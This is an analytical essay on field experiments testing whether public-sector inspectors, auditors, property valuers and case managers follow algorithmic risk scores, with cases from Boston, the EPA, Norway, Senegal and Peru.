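Researchers can test whether a tool helps staff by randomly choosing which cases come with a score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, did this with child-protection workers deciding which families to investigate. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a similar trial with supervisors in Northampton County. Grimon and Mills avoided the problem of selective labels by using hospital records, which show injuries to children whether or not anyone investigated the family. A labour inspectorate might use injury records in the same way, if employers reported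 injuries reliably.

Randomly choosing which cases come with scores helps researchers even without outside records, as Ben-Michael and colleagues prove. Suppose, in another invented example, that researchers randomly divide 2,000 factories into two equal groups, and staff visit 100 in each, seeing scores for only one group. Nobody knows how many factories break the rules, but the number should be about the same in both groups. If staff find 32 violators with scores and 27 without, then they missed about five fewer in the group with scores, whatever the total.

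The calculation fails if the score affects outcomes other than through the decision, for example because a factory owner hears about the score and cleans up. It also fails if the groups affect each other. Inspectors who learn from the scores that a certain type of factory is dangerous may start visiting that type in the other group too, which would make the tool's effect look smaller. An agency could reduce this risk by randomising whole districts.

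A trial of this kind measures the average effect of having access to the tool. In the child-protection trial, workers opened the tool in at least 73 percent of decisions, and the average combines their good overrides with their bad ones. It also does not show how well the tool would have done alone. For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide, so they had to estimate how it would have done. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that such a trial can give only a range for the tool's performance alone, because outcomes are missing for some cases where the tool would have decided differently.

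Sometimes a technical limitation determines which decisions are made with the tool, partly replacing random assignment. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a county whose software could display a child-protection risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared how decisions changed in morning and afternoon meetings after the tool was introduced, assuming that both would have changed in the same way without it.

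### Using faults that show wrong scores

To test whether staff notice a tool's mistakes, researchers need scores they know are wrong, but in child protection they could hardly show staff false scores on purpose, because a child may be in danger. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) instead studied scores that were wrong by accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A fault had entered zeros for some of the facts used to calculate a child-protection score, so a family with a long history could appear to have none.

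The researchers recalculated the scores and compared calls that had displayed similar scores. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated the same share of calls whether that score was right, too low or too high. The shares differed, most clearly when the displayed score was too low.

The comparison relies on the corrected score, which is only a prediction, so a decision that departs from the displayed score and matches the corrected one may still be wrong about the child. Some mismatches arose because records changed after the call, for instance when a different adult became the suspected perpetrator, so the corrected score was sometimes based on facts that staff did not have.

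The fault also did not affect families at random. An input could be wrongly set to zero only if the family had a history to record, and staff could still read that history in the county's records. Researchers can use a fault like this to test whether staff catch bad inputs that they are able to check, but not whether staff would notice errors in the records themselves or a model that gave too much weight to a correct input. The county's staff had also learned the job before the tool existed, and people trained with the score from their first day might check the records less often.

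## Whether inspectors follow risk rankings that beat their own choices

Boston's restaurant pilot is the clearest test of whether inspectors use a ranking that is better than their own. The inspectors mostly kept to their own picks, although the restaurants two algorithms picked turned out to have far more violations.

### Three ways of picking Boston's restaurants

A 2022 draft by Kim and colleagues describes the pilot in detail. Boston had 20 to 30 restaurant inspectors, each covering at least one of 22 wards. The department required two visits a year to every establishment, but inspectors reached only about 40 percent of them. The head inspector wanted them to start with the restaurants that posed the greatest risk to public health.

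The city compared the inspectors' own rankings with those of two algorithms. The simple one ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, which can be calculated in a spreadsheet. The complex one was a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a restaurant. It used more than 30,000 past inspections and data from the review website Yelp, including star ratings and how often reviewers wrote words such as "unclean". The complex model was one of the winning entries in an open contest with more than 700 sign-ups.

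The city's data team asked inspectors to work down lists that combined the three rankings, but inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants assigned over the eight weeks, or about 20 each. The city then filled later lists with unvisited restaurants from earlier ones, so the three rankings no longer contributed equally. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers focused on the 280 visited restaurants that at least one ranking had placed in its top twenty.

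Boston gives a restaurant one point for a minor violation, two for a critical one and five for a serious risk of foodborne illness, such as insufficient refrigeration. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points, compared with 11.7 for those that only the simple algorithm had ranked highly and 11.8 for those that only the random forest had. The difference is equivalent to roughly one extra serious violation per restaurant.

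Kim and colleagues cautiously summarise this as "over 50 percent more violations". The averages above give a gap of more than 70 percent, or about 60 percent if the inspectors also get credit for restaurants that both they and one of the algorithms picked.

The near tie between the algorithms suggests that a city with only its own inspection records could improve on its inspectors' picks by averaging past violations, even though those violations partly reflect how strict the earlier inspectors were. The Yelp data may still have been useful, because with so few visits the true difference between the algorithms could have been about four points in either direction.

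### What the inspectors did with the lists

The draft also shows the gap in visits that the team reported in 2019. Inspectors visited 58 percent of the restaurants that only they had placed in the top twenty, compared with 29 percent of those that only the simple algorithm had placed there and 27 percent of those placed there only by the random forest. Nearly every inspector favoured their own picks, so the gap is not due to a few stubborn people.

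Restaurants in the top twenty of at least two rankings had the most violations, averaging about 14.5 points, but inspectors visited only 30 percent of them.

The published paper's abstract says both that the better predictions "did not result in improved decisions" and that they "do not fully translate" into them. The second, milder claim fits the numbers better. Weighted by number of visits, the draft's averages come to about 9.2 points per visit overall, compared with about 7.9 at restaurants on the inspectors' own lists and 12.6 at restaurants that only the algorithms had picked. By this rough calculation, the city got a little over a quarter of the possible improvement. This assumes that inspectors would otherwise have kept to their own lists, and that the algorithm picks they skipped were as bad as the ones they visited, which nobody can check.

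### Whether the inspectors had better reasons

Inspectors might have passed over these restaurants because they had other aims. When city staff asked them afterwards, inspectors most often cited travel distance. They said the lists didn't factor it in, and that they had tried to visit the closest restaurants that seemed likely to have violations.

The researchers compared the length of each trip with the distance to the nearest restaurant that the algorithm had picked and the inspector had not visited. The unvisited restaurant was often closer than the one the inspector went to next. This comparison may be a little unfair to the inspectors, because the pilot excluded complaint visits and re-inspections. A restaurant that looks out of the way in the data could have been next door to an urgent call.

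There is also little evidence that inspectors were catching up on overdue visits. The restaurants that only they had ranked highly had gone an average of 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 for the simple algorithm's picks and 153 for the random forest's, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The inspectors' picks did not have more serious violations either, and the algorithms' picks had slightly more violations at all three levels of severity. The researchers also compared the number of Yelp reviews, because a dirty kitchen with more customers can make more people ill, and found no significant difference.

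In the published version, Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors overrode the recommendations "partly to consider other organizational objectives without improving outcomes". This weakens the argument that overrides serve aims the ranking leaves out, at least for the aims the researchers could measure. They did not measure whether visits deterred future violations, for example, and small gains in travel time would have been hard to detect in 280 visits.

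Inspectors seem to have relied instead on their own rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot told the researchers that inspectors expected trouble at older businesses, chains, seafood restaurants and cheaper places. The restaurants that only inspectors had ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 years for the simple algorithm's picks and 1.7 for the random forest's. A tenth of the inspectors' picks were chains, compared with none of the random forest's. The differences in seafood and price were small, and Kim and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. Still, inspectors could go on believing for years that older restaurants are dirtier if they seldom visited new ones.

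Algorithm aversion is an unlikely explanation, because the city did not tell inspectors that an algorithm had produced any of the picks. It presented the lists as a "new way of doing inspections" and said the data team had used data to add restaurants likely to have violations. Inspectors reportedly liked the idea. But they had just written their own rankings, so they could tell which restaurants someone had added. They may have trusted their own judgement over anyone else's. If so, they might have followed a list from an experienced colleague no more often, and hiding the computer's role would not help. Friendships with restaurant owners are also an unlikely cause, since inspectors changed wards every two years.

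The inspectors knew why the restaurants had been added, but the field results showing that these were better picks came only after the pilot. The Boston pilot therefore shows that inspectors do not automatically follow better advice, though they might have treated it differently if they had seen its track record. The city kept exploring targeting for a few years, then returned to its old system, which uses complaints and the required number of visits.

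### What other cities' departments reported

The researchers also interviewed health inspection departments in other large American cities. The published paper covers 55 departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable authority to make decisions. Some had run pilots that used data to set priorities.

The 2022 draft gives more detail on the 29 departments that Kim and colleagues had reached by then. Seven had used an algorithm to guide inspections. Two of these had tried sophisticated versions with outside data, and both had gone back to something simpler. Most departments that had never used an algorithm thought they lacked the data or the expertise, but every department had past inspection records, which were all that Boston's simple algorithm needed. About three-quarters of the 29 were behind on their inspections.

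More than 70 percent of the departments rated inspectors' discretion as very important. One manager said that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections as the season approaches, because they get busier and fall behind on hygiene, and that software might not account for this. Others wanted inspectors to choose several bad restaurants in one area rather than drive across the county. Two departments said that discretion helped to prevent burnout, which would be a benefit even if it didn't improve hit rates. Managers gave these reasons in interviews, and no one had tested whether their inspectors used discretion in these ways.

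In one department with 36 inspectors, 39 percent never used the algorithm's recommendations, and only four inspectors used them every week. Dislike of the tool was not the reason, since 47 percent called it useful or extremely useful in the department's own survey and only 6 percent said it was not useful. An earlier algorithm that used Twitter data had also been 64 percent more effective than inspectors. It is unclear whether the inspectors knew this figure, but the case shows that inspectors may make little use of algorithmic recommendations even when their department has evidence that algorithms work.

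### The EPA's contest between staff and a model

The EPA tested its hazardous-waste model in the field before asking inspectors to use it. The model ranks large quantity generators, sites that produce at least 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, or more than one kilogram of the most dangerous kinds. These sites include factories, hospitals and universities.

Greenstone (2018), in *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting*, describes how his University of Chicago team trained a random forest on records from 2000 to 2013 to predict which sites would have severe violations in 2014. The model's picks raised the detection of severe violations by about 50 percent compared with the EPA's usual choices.

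The University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab, which Greenstone directs, recalls that "regulators remained unconvinced". The selective labels in the 2014 data gave them some reason for doubt. The lab therefore proposed what it calls a horse race.

According to EPA (2023), the evaluation was randomised and ran across the agency's regions from fiscal year 2017 to 2019. Staff chose half of the sites and the model chose the other half. According to Greenstone's slides, one purpose of the test was to help build inspectors' confidence in the tool before the national release.

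By October 2018, inspectors had found severe violations at 22 percent of the sites staff chose and 40 percent of the sites the model chose. The final paper, *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, reports a 79 percent increase in the hit rate. The University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab's web page, *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*, gives 82 percent as "results to date". Neither source explains the difference, but 82 percent matches the 2018 figures (40 divided by 22 is 1.82). It is probably an interim figure, so 79 percent is the better one to use. ACT-IAC's *Enforcement Targeting* (2022), an entry in a list of government AI projects, gives 47 percent. That is close to the paper's estimate from past data, so it probably does not describe the field test.

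Greenstone also estimated what the model could do for the whole programme. The EPA carried out about 1,190 hazardous-waste inspections in fiscal year 2017. At a hit rate of 40 percent instead of 22, it would have found 214 more severe violators:

1,190 × (0.40 − 0.22) ≈ 214.

Or it could have found the same number with 535 fewer inspections. Both figures are probably too high, because they depend on the hit rate staying at 40 percent if the model chose every inspection.

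The field test gives strong evidence that the model's picks were better than those of EPA staff, but none about voluntary use.

### After the national rollout

The results persuaded the EPA's managers. The agency gave new scores to its regional offices and to the states for their fiscal year 2021 inspection plans, and decided to publish later scores on its online enforcement database. In April 2026, hazardous-waste targeting was the only operational AI use that the agency classed as high-impact, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). The agency's AI strategy (EPA, 2025) still calls enforcement targeting a "proof-of-concept model", though it cites an inventory that the agency consulted in August 2024. None of these accounts gives the share of inspections that staff chose using the scores.

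Even if staff followed the scores closely, the effect might be smaller than the field test suggests, because federal policy already determines much of which sites get inspected. The EPA expects inspectors to visit 20 percent of large quantity generators each year, so that every site gets a visit within five years. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026), 38 of 53 states and territories committed to this plan from 2020 to 2024. These 38 still have to visit their low-scoring sites eventually, so a ranking mainly helps them reach the worst sites sooner. The other 15 had alternative plans for at least one year, which allowed them to move inspections to other kinds of sites.

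The EPA led only 8 percent of the 8,800 inspections of large quantity generators in those five years, and state agencies led nearly all the rest. State staff may find a result from a federal test less convincing than one from their own sites.

A planned trial would directly study how inspectors use risk scores when use is voluntary. The Chicago researchers have built the EPA a second model, which predicts violations of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It*, a project listing from a research network that funds randomised trials, describes a plan to give inspectors the predictions in stages. Researchers could then compare inspectors who already have the scores with those still waiting. They would also survey and interview inspectors about their beliefs, inspection strategies and what keeps them from using the scores.

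The trial would use satellite data as well as the agency's records. Satellites can detect some pollution even at plants that no one inspects, so the data would reduce the problem of selective labels. The project is listed in J-PAL's Winter 2026 funding round, still as a proposal and with no results.

### Norway's targeting tool and checklists

Norway's labour inspectorate has used machine learning both to choose workplaces and to help inspectors during visits. EU-OSHA's *The future role of big data and machine learning*, an article by Dahl and Starren (2019), reports that the inspectorate's targeting tool appears to identify high-risk companies quite precisely. The article recommends combining artificial and human intelligence, and warns that without good methods for setting priorities, risk-based inspection may remain an official policy with no practical effect. A good ranking could also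 have no practical effect if inspectors ignore it, and the tool's accuracy alone does not show whether they visited the companies it identified.

In the inspectorate's checklist study, described earlier, seven volunteers used a program that suggests what to check. They found more violations in hotels and restaurants but not in construction. Flogard and colleagues encouraged the volunteers to accept the extra items that the program proposed during a visit. Forty-nine percent of those items turned up a violation, compared with 35 percent of all items on the program's checklists.

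The inspectors said they had found violations they would not normally have thought of, and that seeing the estimated probabilities helped. But they complained that each checklist was different, so they could not memorise it and had to concentrate on it more during the visit. They also said the extra violations meant more paperwork afterwards.

They did not treat every suggestion as relevant. They marked 31 percent of the items as irrelevant or left them unchecked in construction, compared with only 4 percent in hotels and restaurants. The study does not report how often they declined the extra items, so their rate of following the suggestions cannot be compared with Boston's.

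The Norwegian inspectors were volunteers, so they may have been more receptive than Boston's. They also gave up less, because an extra question takes a few minutes, whereas a Boston inspector who visited an unfamiliar restaurant had to skip one she thought was worse. The Norwegian inspectors also found out immediately whether the question had been worth asking.

The study also suggests that inspectors are right to be wary of accuracy estimates based only on past records. Simulations predicted that 32 or 50 percent of the program's checklist items would reveal violations, depending on the method. In the field, only 24 percent did, after adjusting for the inspectorate's usual mix of industries. That was still better than the 17 percent for paper checklists, and the inspectorate planned to develop the program for national use. At the EPA, by contrast, the model did better in the field than past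 data had suggested.

### What would show whether proof changes behaviour

None of these studies varied only what inspectors knew about a tool's accuracy. Boston's inspectors saw no field results, and the EPA has results but no published figures on whether its inspectors act on them. The Clean Air Act trial would show whether inspectors use the scores they receive. But if they all already know about the hazardous-waste test, the trial could not show how much that knowledge affected their use of the scores.

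Inspectors may not follow a risk ranking even after seeing proof that it beats their own choices. Kim and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people underused statistical forecasts even after learning that their own were far less accurate. They also cite research which found that people often return to their own judgement after seeing an algorithm make a mistake.

At a hit rate of 40 percent, six out of ten visits to the EPA model's picks find no severe violation. An inspector who makes these visits may well conclude that the tool is usually wrong, unless someone reminds her that about eight out of ten visits to her own picks would have found none.

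A better experiment would give every office the same ranking and the same freedom to ignore it. Half of the offices, chosen at random, would also see results from a recent local test comparing the hit rate of the tool's picks with that of the office's own picks. If those offices followed the ranking more than the others, seeing the test results would be the reason.

Sending inspectors to a random sample of the tool's picks that they had declined might be more persuasive. They would see for themselves whether they had been right to decline those sites. The agency would also learn the hit rate at declined sites, which it needs for the override-value test.

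Another group of offices could receive the ranking sorted into convenient routes, without any evidence of its accuracy. If this increased visits to the tool's picks more than showing inspectors the evidence did, the Boston inspectors' complaint about distance would deserve more weight than the researchers gave it. The agency should count the violations found as well as the picks followed in every group, because inspectors impressed by a tool's average performance may start to follow its bad advice too.

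Boston's 20 to 30 inspectors would be too few to divide among so many groups, so several cities or states would have to run the experiment together. It should also last longer than eight weeks, to see whether inspectors keep using the ranking once it is no longer new.

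## Whether staff know things the data leave out

Boston's restaurant inspectors and the EPA's staff both picked worse sites than a model did. But tax inspectors in Senegal picked cases that revealed far more evasion than those picked by a risk score. Defenders of staff discretion would expect some results like Senegal's, because they think staff know things that aren't in the data.

Three field experiments help show when staff know things the data leave out. Two were in Senegal, on tax audits and property values, and the third was in Peru's environmental enforcement agency. In each, a formula replaced the decisions of some staff while others decided as before. Staff beat the formula at choosing audits and probably at assigning cases in Peru, but did much worse at valuing property. Staff were not asked to accept or override recommendations case by case, so the experiments compare staff knowledge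 with the information a tool uses.

### Tax audits in Senegal

Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) wrote in the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, that inspectors' private information might help them find evasion, but that letting them choose firms also "opens the door to discrimination". Project slides from EDI (2018), a research programme on economic development, report a survey in which inspectors often relied on private information. The inspectors also had trouble getting data that linked a firm's records across offices.

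The researchers linked company, value-added and payroll tax returns to customs and procurement data, and built a risk score that followed what the slides call international "best practice". Such records can expose a firm that declares fewer sales than the government alone bought from it, but they are less useful against a shop that takes cash and writes nothing down.

Inspectors chose half of the year's audits, and the rest were chosen using the score. The score-selected audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors' and detected 47 percent less evasion. Bachas and colleagues also found them less cost-effective. These audits did not reduce corruption either, although reducing it is a common reason for taking the choice of firms away from inspectors.

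These figures date from early 2026. The September 2025 version gave 18 points and 89 percent, and the World Bank later replaced that abstract under the same paper number. The Bank's reviewers reran the researchers' code on the confidential tax data, and their report of 30 January 2026 confirms that the code reproduces every table and figure in the main text. The report does not describe what the researchers had changed, and neither abstract gives a reason. The gap in completed audits barely moved while the gap in evasion nearly halved, so the researchers probably changed how they measured or averaged the sums detected. A few very large audits can change such an average substantially.

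Earlier versions of the study gave different results. *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021) reported equivalent evasion rates for the two kinds of audit. According to an earlier abstract by Brockmeyer, inspectors' picks were more likely to uncover evasion, but the amounts were similar. The score did not beat the inspectors in any of these versions, though how far it fell short is much less certain.

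### Bad picks or unfinished audits

The score may have selected worse audit targets, or inspectors may have neglected the firms it selected. These explanations call for different remedies, because a better formula would not help if nobody carried out the audits it recommended.

Some arithmetic shows how much the missing audits could explain. Suppose the 47 percent treats an audit that never took place as having found nothing, and suppose inspectors completed 60 percent of their own picks (an invented figure) and so 43 percent of the score's. If completed audits of both kinds found the same amount on average, the score's half of the programme would have detected 28 percent less evasion:

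0.17 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.28.

The rest of the gap would have to come from the completed audits, each of which would have yielded about a quarter less than an audit the inspector had picked. Missing audits could explain the whole gap only if inspectors had completed no more than about 36 percent of their own picks. If the 47 percent covers only completed audits, the missing audits explain none of the gap, and the total loss was larger.

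It is also unclear why inspectors left audits selected by the score undone. They may have known that a firm had closed or kept honest books, which would be a sensible reason to skip it, or they may have preferred their own cases. According to Brockmeyer's abstract, the recorded differences between the two groups of firms cannot explain the lower completion rate. This finding is equally consistent with private knowledge and reluctance.

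The International Growth Centre's policy article *Intelligent taxation and AI* calls implementation the main bottleneck. Bachas and colleagues put more weight on inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. Their best evidence is a test of a machine-learning method on the same problem. The method was a random forest, according to the *README* for their replication files (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025). Even that would have raised detected evasion only moderately. So the crude formula was not the only problem, although a model trained on past audits can learn little about the kinds of firm that nobody audited.

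Part of the inspectors' advantage may have required no private knowledge. In the 2021 version, they chose larger firms on average, and so collected more in fines even though evasion rates were the same. When two firms hide the same share of their turnover, the larger one owes more. Turnover is on the tax return, so a score designed to find the most money, rather than the highest risk, could also have favoured large firms.

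Inspectors may also have worked less hard on cases they had not chosen. According to Brockmeyer's abstract, the audits selected by the score were faster and needed fewer staff. Either less effort by inspectors or smaller firms could explain this.

The trial is decent evidence that this score should not have replaced the inspectors, but I don't think it proves they knew things the data left out.

### Property values in Dakar

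The same tax administration let researchers test a formula on another decision, how much each property in the capital is worth. Senegal taxes the yearly rent that a property earns or could earn on the market (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr 2026, *Discretion versus algorithms*). The administration had almost no data on rents, and officials found a contract for only 2.6 percent of the rentals they recorded. Officials had always valued properties by visiting them, talking to whoever was in and using their judgement.

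Between June 2021 and April 2023 the administration carried out its first digital property census in Dakar. The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two equal groups. In one group officials set the property values themselves, while in the other they recorded what they saw and a formula calculated values from their entries and satellite data. According to *Adopting an algorithm improves tax equity*, Knebelmann's post about an earlier version of the study, officials entered 18 characteristics, such as the type of fence and whether there was a balcony. For the second group the researchers also calculated values from location and built area alone, with no input from officials.

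The experiment is unusual because the researchers had something close to the right answers. Certified real-estate assessors, who have more training and higher pay than the census officials, valued 2,289 of the properties. The assessors' values did not depend on what anyone had decided, so the experiment avoided the problem of selective labels, which affects most studies of this kind.

The formula that used officials' entries cut the average gap between assessed and market values by 45 percent, compared with 56 percent for the formula that left them out.

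The officials' errors also favoured the rich. Under the tax code, the most expensive fifth of properties should pay 8.6 percent of their rental value and the cheapest fifth 4.4 percent. When officials set the values, the most expensive fifth paid 1.7 percent, about a fifth of what they owed, and the cheapest fifth paid 3.8 percent. The formula with officials' entries raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 5.2 percent, and the satellite formula raised it to 6.6 percent. Owners of similar homes also got very different bills, partly because officials valued property so differently. Which official made the visit accounted for 34 percent of the variation in the gap.

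Officials apparently undervalued expensive houses because they had little idea what such houses rent for, rather than because owners bribed them. To test for bribery, Knebelmann and colleagues showed officials photographs of properties and asked what they were worth. Nobody could gain from a wrong answer, yet officials undervalued the expensive ones just as they did in the field. In the earlier version of the study, their average guess put a top-end property in the middle fifth of the market. They also undervalued expensive houses to a similar degree whether or not they had met the owner, and a bribe would normally require a meeting.

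Officials based some of their judgements on their own sense of fairness. When the researchers described an owner as retired, officials valued the property in the same photograph 31 percent lower. People in Dakar associate retirement with hardship, but retired owners in the study had neither cheaper properties nor lower incomes. The lower valuations, even if compassionate, rested on a mistaken belief and changed a figure that is supposed to measure rent.

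### How wrong entries spoiled the better formula

In the earlier version, the detailed formula used more information than the satellite formula and was more accurate. It put 60 percent of a test sample within 30 percent of market value, compared with 54 percent for the satellite formula. This advantage disappeared when officials recorded the characteristics, because they entered some of them wrongly. Knebelmann gives the example of cladding, the material that covers the outside walls.

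For example, suppose a house with stone cladding has a true rental value of 3 million francs a year. The satellite formula estimates 2.6 million from its location and size. The detailed formula gives higher estimates for stone cladding, which is associated with higher rents, and would estimate 2.9 million if the official recorded the stone. He records bare cement instead, so it estimates 2.2 million. The detailed formula is working as designed, but the wrong entry makes its estimate less accurate than that of the satellite formula, which doesn't use wall material.

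Each extra characteristic can therefore do harm as well as good. It helps if officials record it accurately, but a wrong entry does more damage the more weight the formula gives it. An agency that tests a tool on carefully collected data will see the benefit but miss most of the harm from recording errors.

Many agencies are attracted to a compromise in which staff supply the observations and software does the calculation. In Dakar, this produced better values than officials' free judgement but worse ones than a formula that did not involve officials. Staff still had discretion over the data they entered, much as Zouridis and colleagues warned could happen, though Knebelmann and colleagues describe errors in Dakar rather than officials steering the result. They also conclude that neither more training, nor practice on the job, nor stricter selection of officials would have improved the values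 much.

### Where Dakar's officials did know something

Cheap properties were an exception, because the formulas were more likely than officials to overvalue them. This matters because the owners are likely to be poor. Officials also came closer to the formula's accuracy on these properties when they had met the owner or when the property was rented, in which case a tenant can tell them the rent.

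The officials had real local knowledge, but only about one part of the market. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that the administration let officials value the cheapest fifth of properties and use the satellite formula for the rest. The administration would have to identify the cheapest fifth in advance, which Knebelmann proposes to do from location and built area. The suggestion comes from an analysis of the experiment's results and was not tested in the experiment itself.

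The comparison could have favored the formulas, because the researchers fitted them to 4,916 values set by assessors and then judged them against assessors' values. A formula that copied the assessors' mistakes would have scored well. To address this, the researchers tested the formulas on properties left out of the fitting. They also refitted the formulas to values from their own surveys, and these versions were less accurate but still beat the officials.

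The objection still matters, because the formulas relied on the judgement of a few expensive experts as well as on satellite images. They extended that judgement across a whole city, and the census officials they outperformed were not experts. If those officials had been certified assessors, the formulas might have offered no benefit except saving money.

### Assigning cases in Peru

In Peru the question was what staff knew about their colleagues, rather than about firms or houses. The country's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, sends inspectors' reports to legal analysts, who draft the charges, assess the firm's response and prepare the decision on a fine. The analysts have nine months from the notice of charges, or twelve with an extension, before the case expires and the agency has to close it.

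Team leaders used to assign these cases as they saw fit, which often left some analysts with far more work than others. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog, hired dozens of temporary analysts and built an algorithm to distribute the work. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes how the algorithm sorted cases by economic sector and by how soon they would lapse, shuffled them at random and divided them evenly among the analysts in each sector. It then selected the cases each analyst had time for and scheduled them. The agency repeated this with 100 different shuffles and kept the version expected to finish the most cases by the end of the year.

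The algorithm thus had a good deal of data about the cases but very little about the analysts beyond their sector and available time. The agency could hardly have supplied more about 34 of them, because it had not yet hired them when it ran the program in June.

The experiment covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The algorithm first drew up case lists for all the analysts. The agency then erased the control group's lists and asked managers to distribute those cases themselves, so that managers and the algorithm worked from the same pool. Managers assigned 572 cases to 39 analysts, and the algorithm assigned 833 to the other 56. The researchers also displayed the algorithm's suggested completion dates for some randomly chosen cases, but analysts were free to ignore the dates.

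Analysts finished 40.4 percent of cases by 31 December: 44.1 percent of those assigned by managers and 37.8 percent of those assigned by the algorithm. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that automatic assignment reduced timely completion by about 5 percentage points. Displaying a suggested date raised it by about 4 points.

Neither estimate is very firm. Without the adjustments, the algorithm's effect is 4.3 points, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points either way. The researchers also randomly reshuffled 1,000 times which analysts counted as having had the algorithm, and about 7 percent of the shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one. Still, they had registered a prediction that the algorithm would do better, and there is no sign that it did.

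Fines and appeals did not detectably change, so managers do not seem to have gained speed through sloppier legal work. This evidence is limited because only cases that got far enough led to fines or appeals, and the researchers could not measure how many corrections the drafts had needed, although they had planned to.

### What the managers were doing

Ferreira and Cermeño León think managers did better because they gave difficult cases to analysts who could handle them. The agency had labelled about half the cases complex before the experiment. When managers assigned the work, cases given to experienced analysts (those with roughly five or more years of legal analysis) were about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than cases given to others. On the algorithm's lists, the difference was 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

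The delays fit this account, since the algorithm lowered the on-time rate by less than 1 point on simple cases and by about 9.5 points on complex ones. But this difference is only just detectable, and in another of the paper's models it is smaller and could be due to chance. Experienced analysts were also no more likely to finish on time overall, once the researchers had adjusted for other factors. The explanation holds only if they are better at complex cases in particular, which the main estimates do not test directly.

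Ferreira and Cermeño León describe the managers' advantage as tacit knowledge, such as who writes well and who is reliable under pressure. Managers may well have used it, but the study documents matching only on case complexity and the analyst's years of experience, both of which the agency had on file. A program could have given complex cases to experienced analysts, at least those already on the payroll, but this one did not because it was designed to spread the work evenly. The experiment therefore shows that a manager can beat an algorithm that ignores who is good at what, but it doesn't test whether a manager can beat one that takes this into account.

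The managers may also have chosen cases better than usual, because they had fewer analysts to find cases for and could think harder about each one. Ferreira and Cermeño León point out that this could exaggerate the advantage of discretion.

The finding on suggested dates is the more practical one, since the dates left every decision with staff. Among cases on the same analyst's list, a suggested date raised timely completion by about 5 points where managers had assigned the work and by almost nothing where the algorithm had. The study has too few cases to be sure that this difference is real. Analysts may also have finished dated cases by putting off undated ones. Analysts whose managers gave them a larger share of dated cases finished more of their work overall, which suggests otherwise. But managers may have given those cases to their quickest people.

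### Why the formula won in Dakar

The Dakar formulas were trained on thousands of correct answers, or at least expert ones, but nothing similar existed for the Senegalese tax audits. Knebelmann and colleagues draw this contrast, explaining that the designers of the audit score could not observe evasion in advance and so had to rely on a formula based on general practice. Peru's algorithm had no measure of how well an analyst worked.

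Better records can change the outcome even in tax. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, uses the tax returns and audits of all Italy's sole proprietors. It estimates that replacing the least promising tenth of audits with an algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 percent. The estimate comes from past data, not a field trial, and auditors would still choose the other nine-tenths. The International Growth Centre reports a starker case from Paraguay's customs, where early results suggest that an algorithm raises the share of inspected shipments with fraud from 18 to 73 percent while cutting full inspections by about 70 percent. At those rates, officials who used to find 18 frauds in 100 inspections would find about 22 in 30.

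Large datasets do not help much if they record the wrong thing. The International Growth Centre also describes an Indian state where a model accurately identified "ghost firms", which exist only to sell false invoices, but did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. The model had learned from proxies for fraud that did not match what officials could prove in law. An experienced officer may know which suspicions will survive an appeal, but this is knowledge of the legal process more than of the firm.

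Property values are also easier to predict than tax evasion by firms. In the earlier version of the Dakar study, location and built area alone accounted for 87 percent of the variation in market value. Owners can't hide a house's location, and they rarely reduce its built area to save tax. A firm that evades tax, however, tries to look normal in the records used to score it. Managers in Peru faced a different complication, because the best person for a case depended on who else needed that person.

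Staff differ in how much feedback they get on their judgments. A tax inspector learns at the end of an audit whether her hunch was right, and a team leader in Peru read his analysts' drafts. Officials in Dakar, however, wrote down a value for each house and moved to the next. Most rents were informal and nobody reported them, so an official could misjudge villas for years without finding out. I suspect feedback matters more than intelligence or effort, but it is not sufficient. Boston's restaurant inspectors saw the result of every visit they made and were still worse than the algorithms at choosing which restaurants to inspect.

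The Dakar results also show that disagreement alone is not evidence of knowledge. The officials were mostly guessing, and a property's recorded features explained only a quarter of the variation in the values they set. Without the assessors' benchmark, the rest of the variation could have been mistaken for subtle local knowledge that no database contained.

### What would settle it

An agency can find out whether its staff know something useful by comparing cases that look identical to the tool. Take 400 firms with the same risk score. Before any audits, inspectors mark the 200 that they think are evading. The agency then audits 100 marked and 100 unmarked firms, chosen at random within each group. If it finds evasion at 45 of the marked firms and 30 of the unmarked ones, the inspectors' marks contain information that the score lacks:

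0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15.

If the agency finds 37 and 36, the inspectors do not know things the data leave out, however confident they were. The random choice is essential, but it requires the agency to audit firms that neither its staff nor its software would have picked.

As in Senegal, the result would be hard to interpret if auditors neglected some of the firms. The 2018 slides on the Senegal trial list random selection as a third way of choosing cases, alongside selection by inspectors and by the score. Comparison with a random group would show whether the cases chosen using the score were poor choices or the inspectors' choices were just very good.

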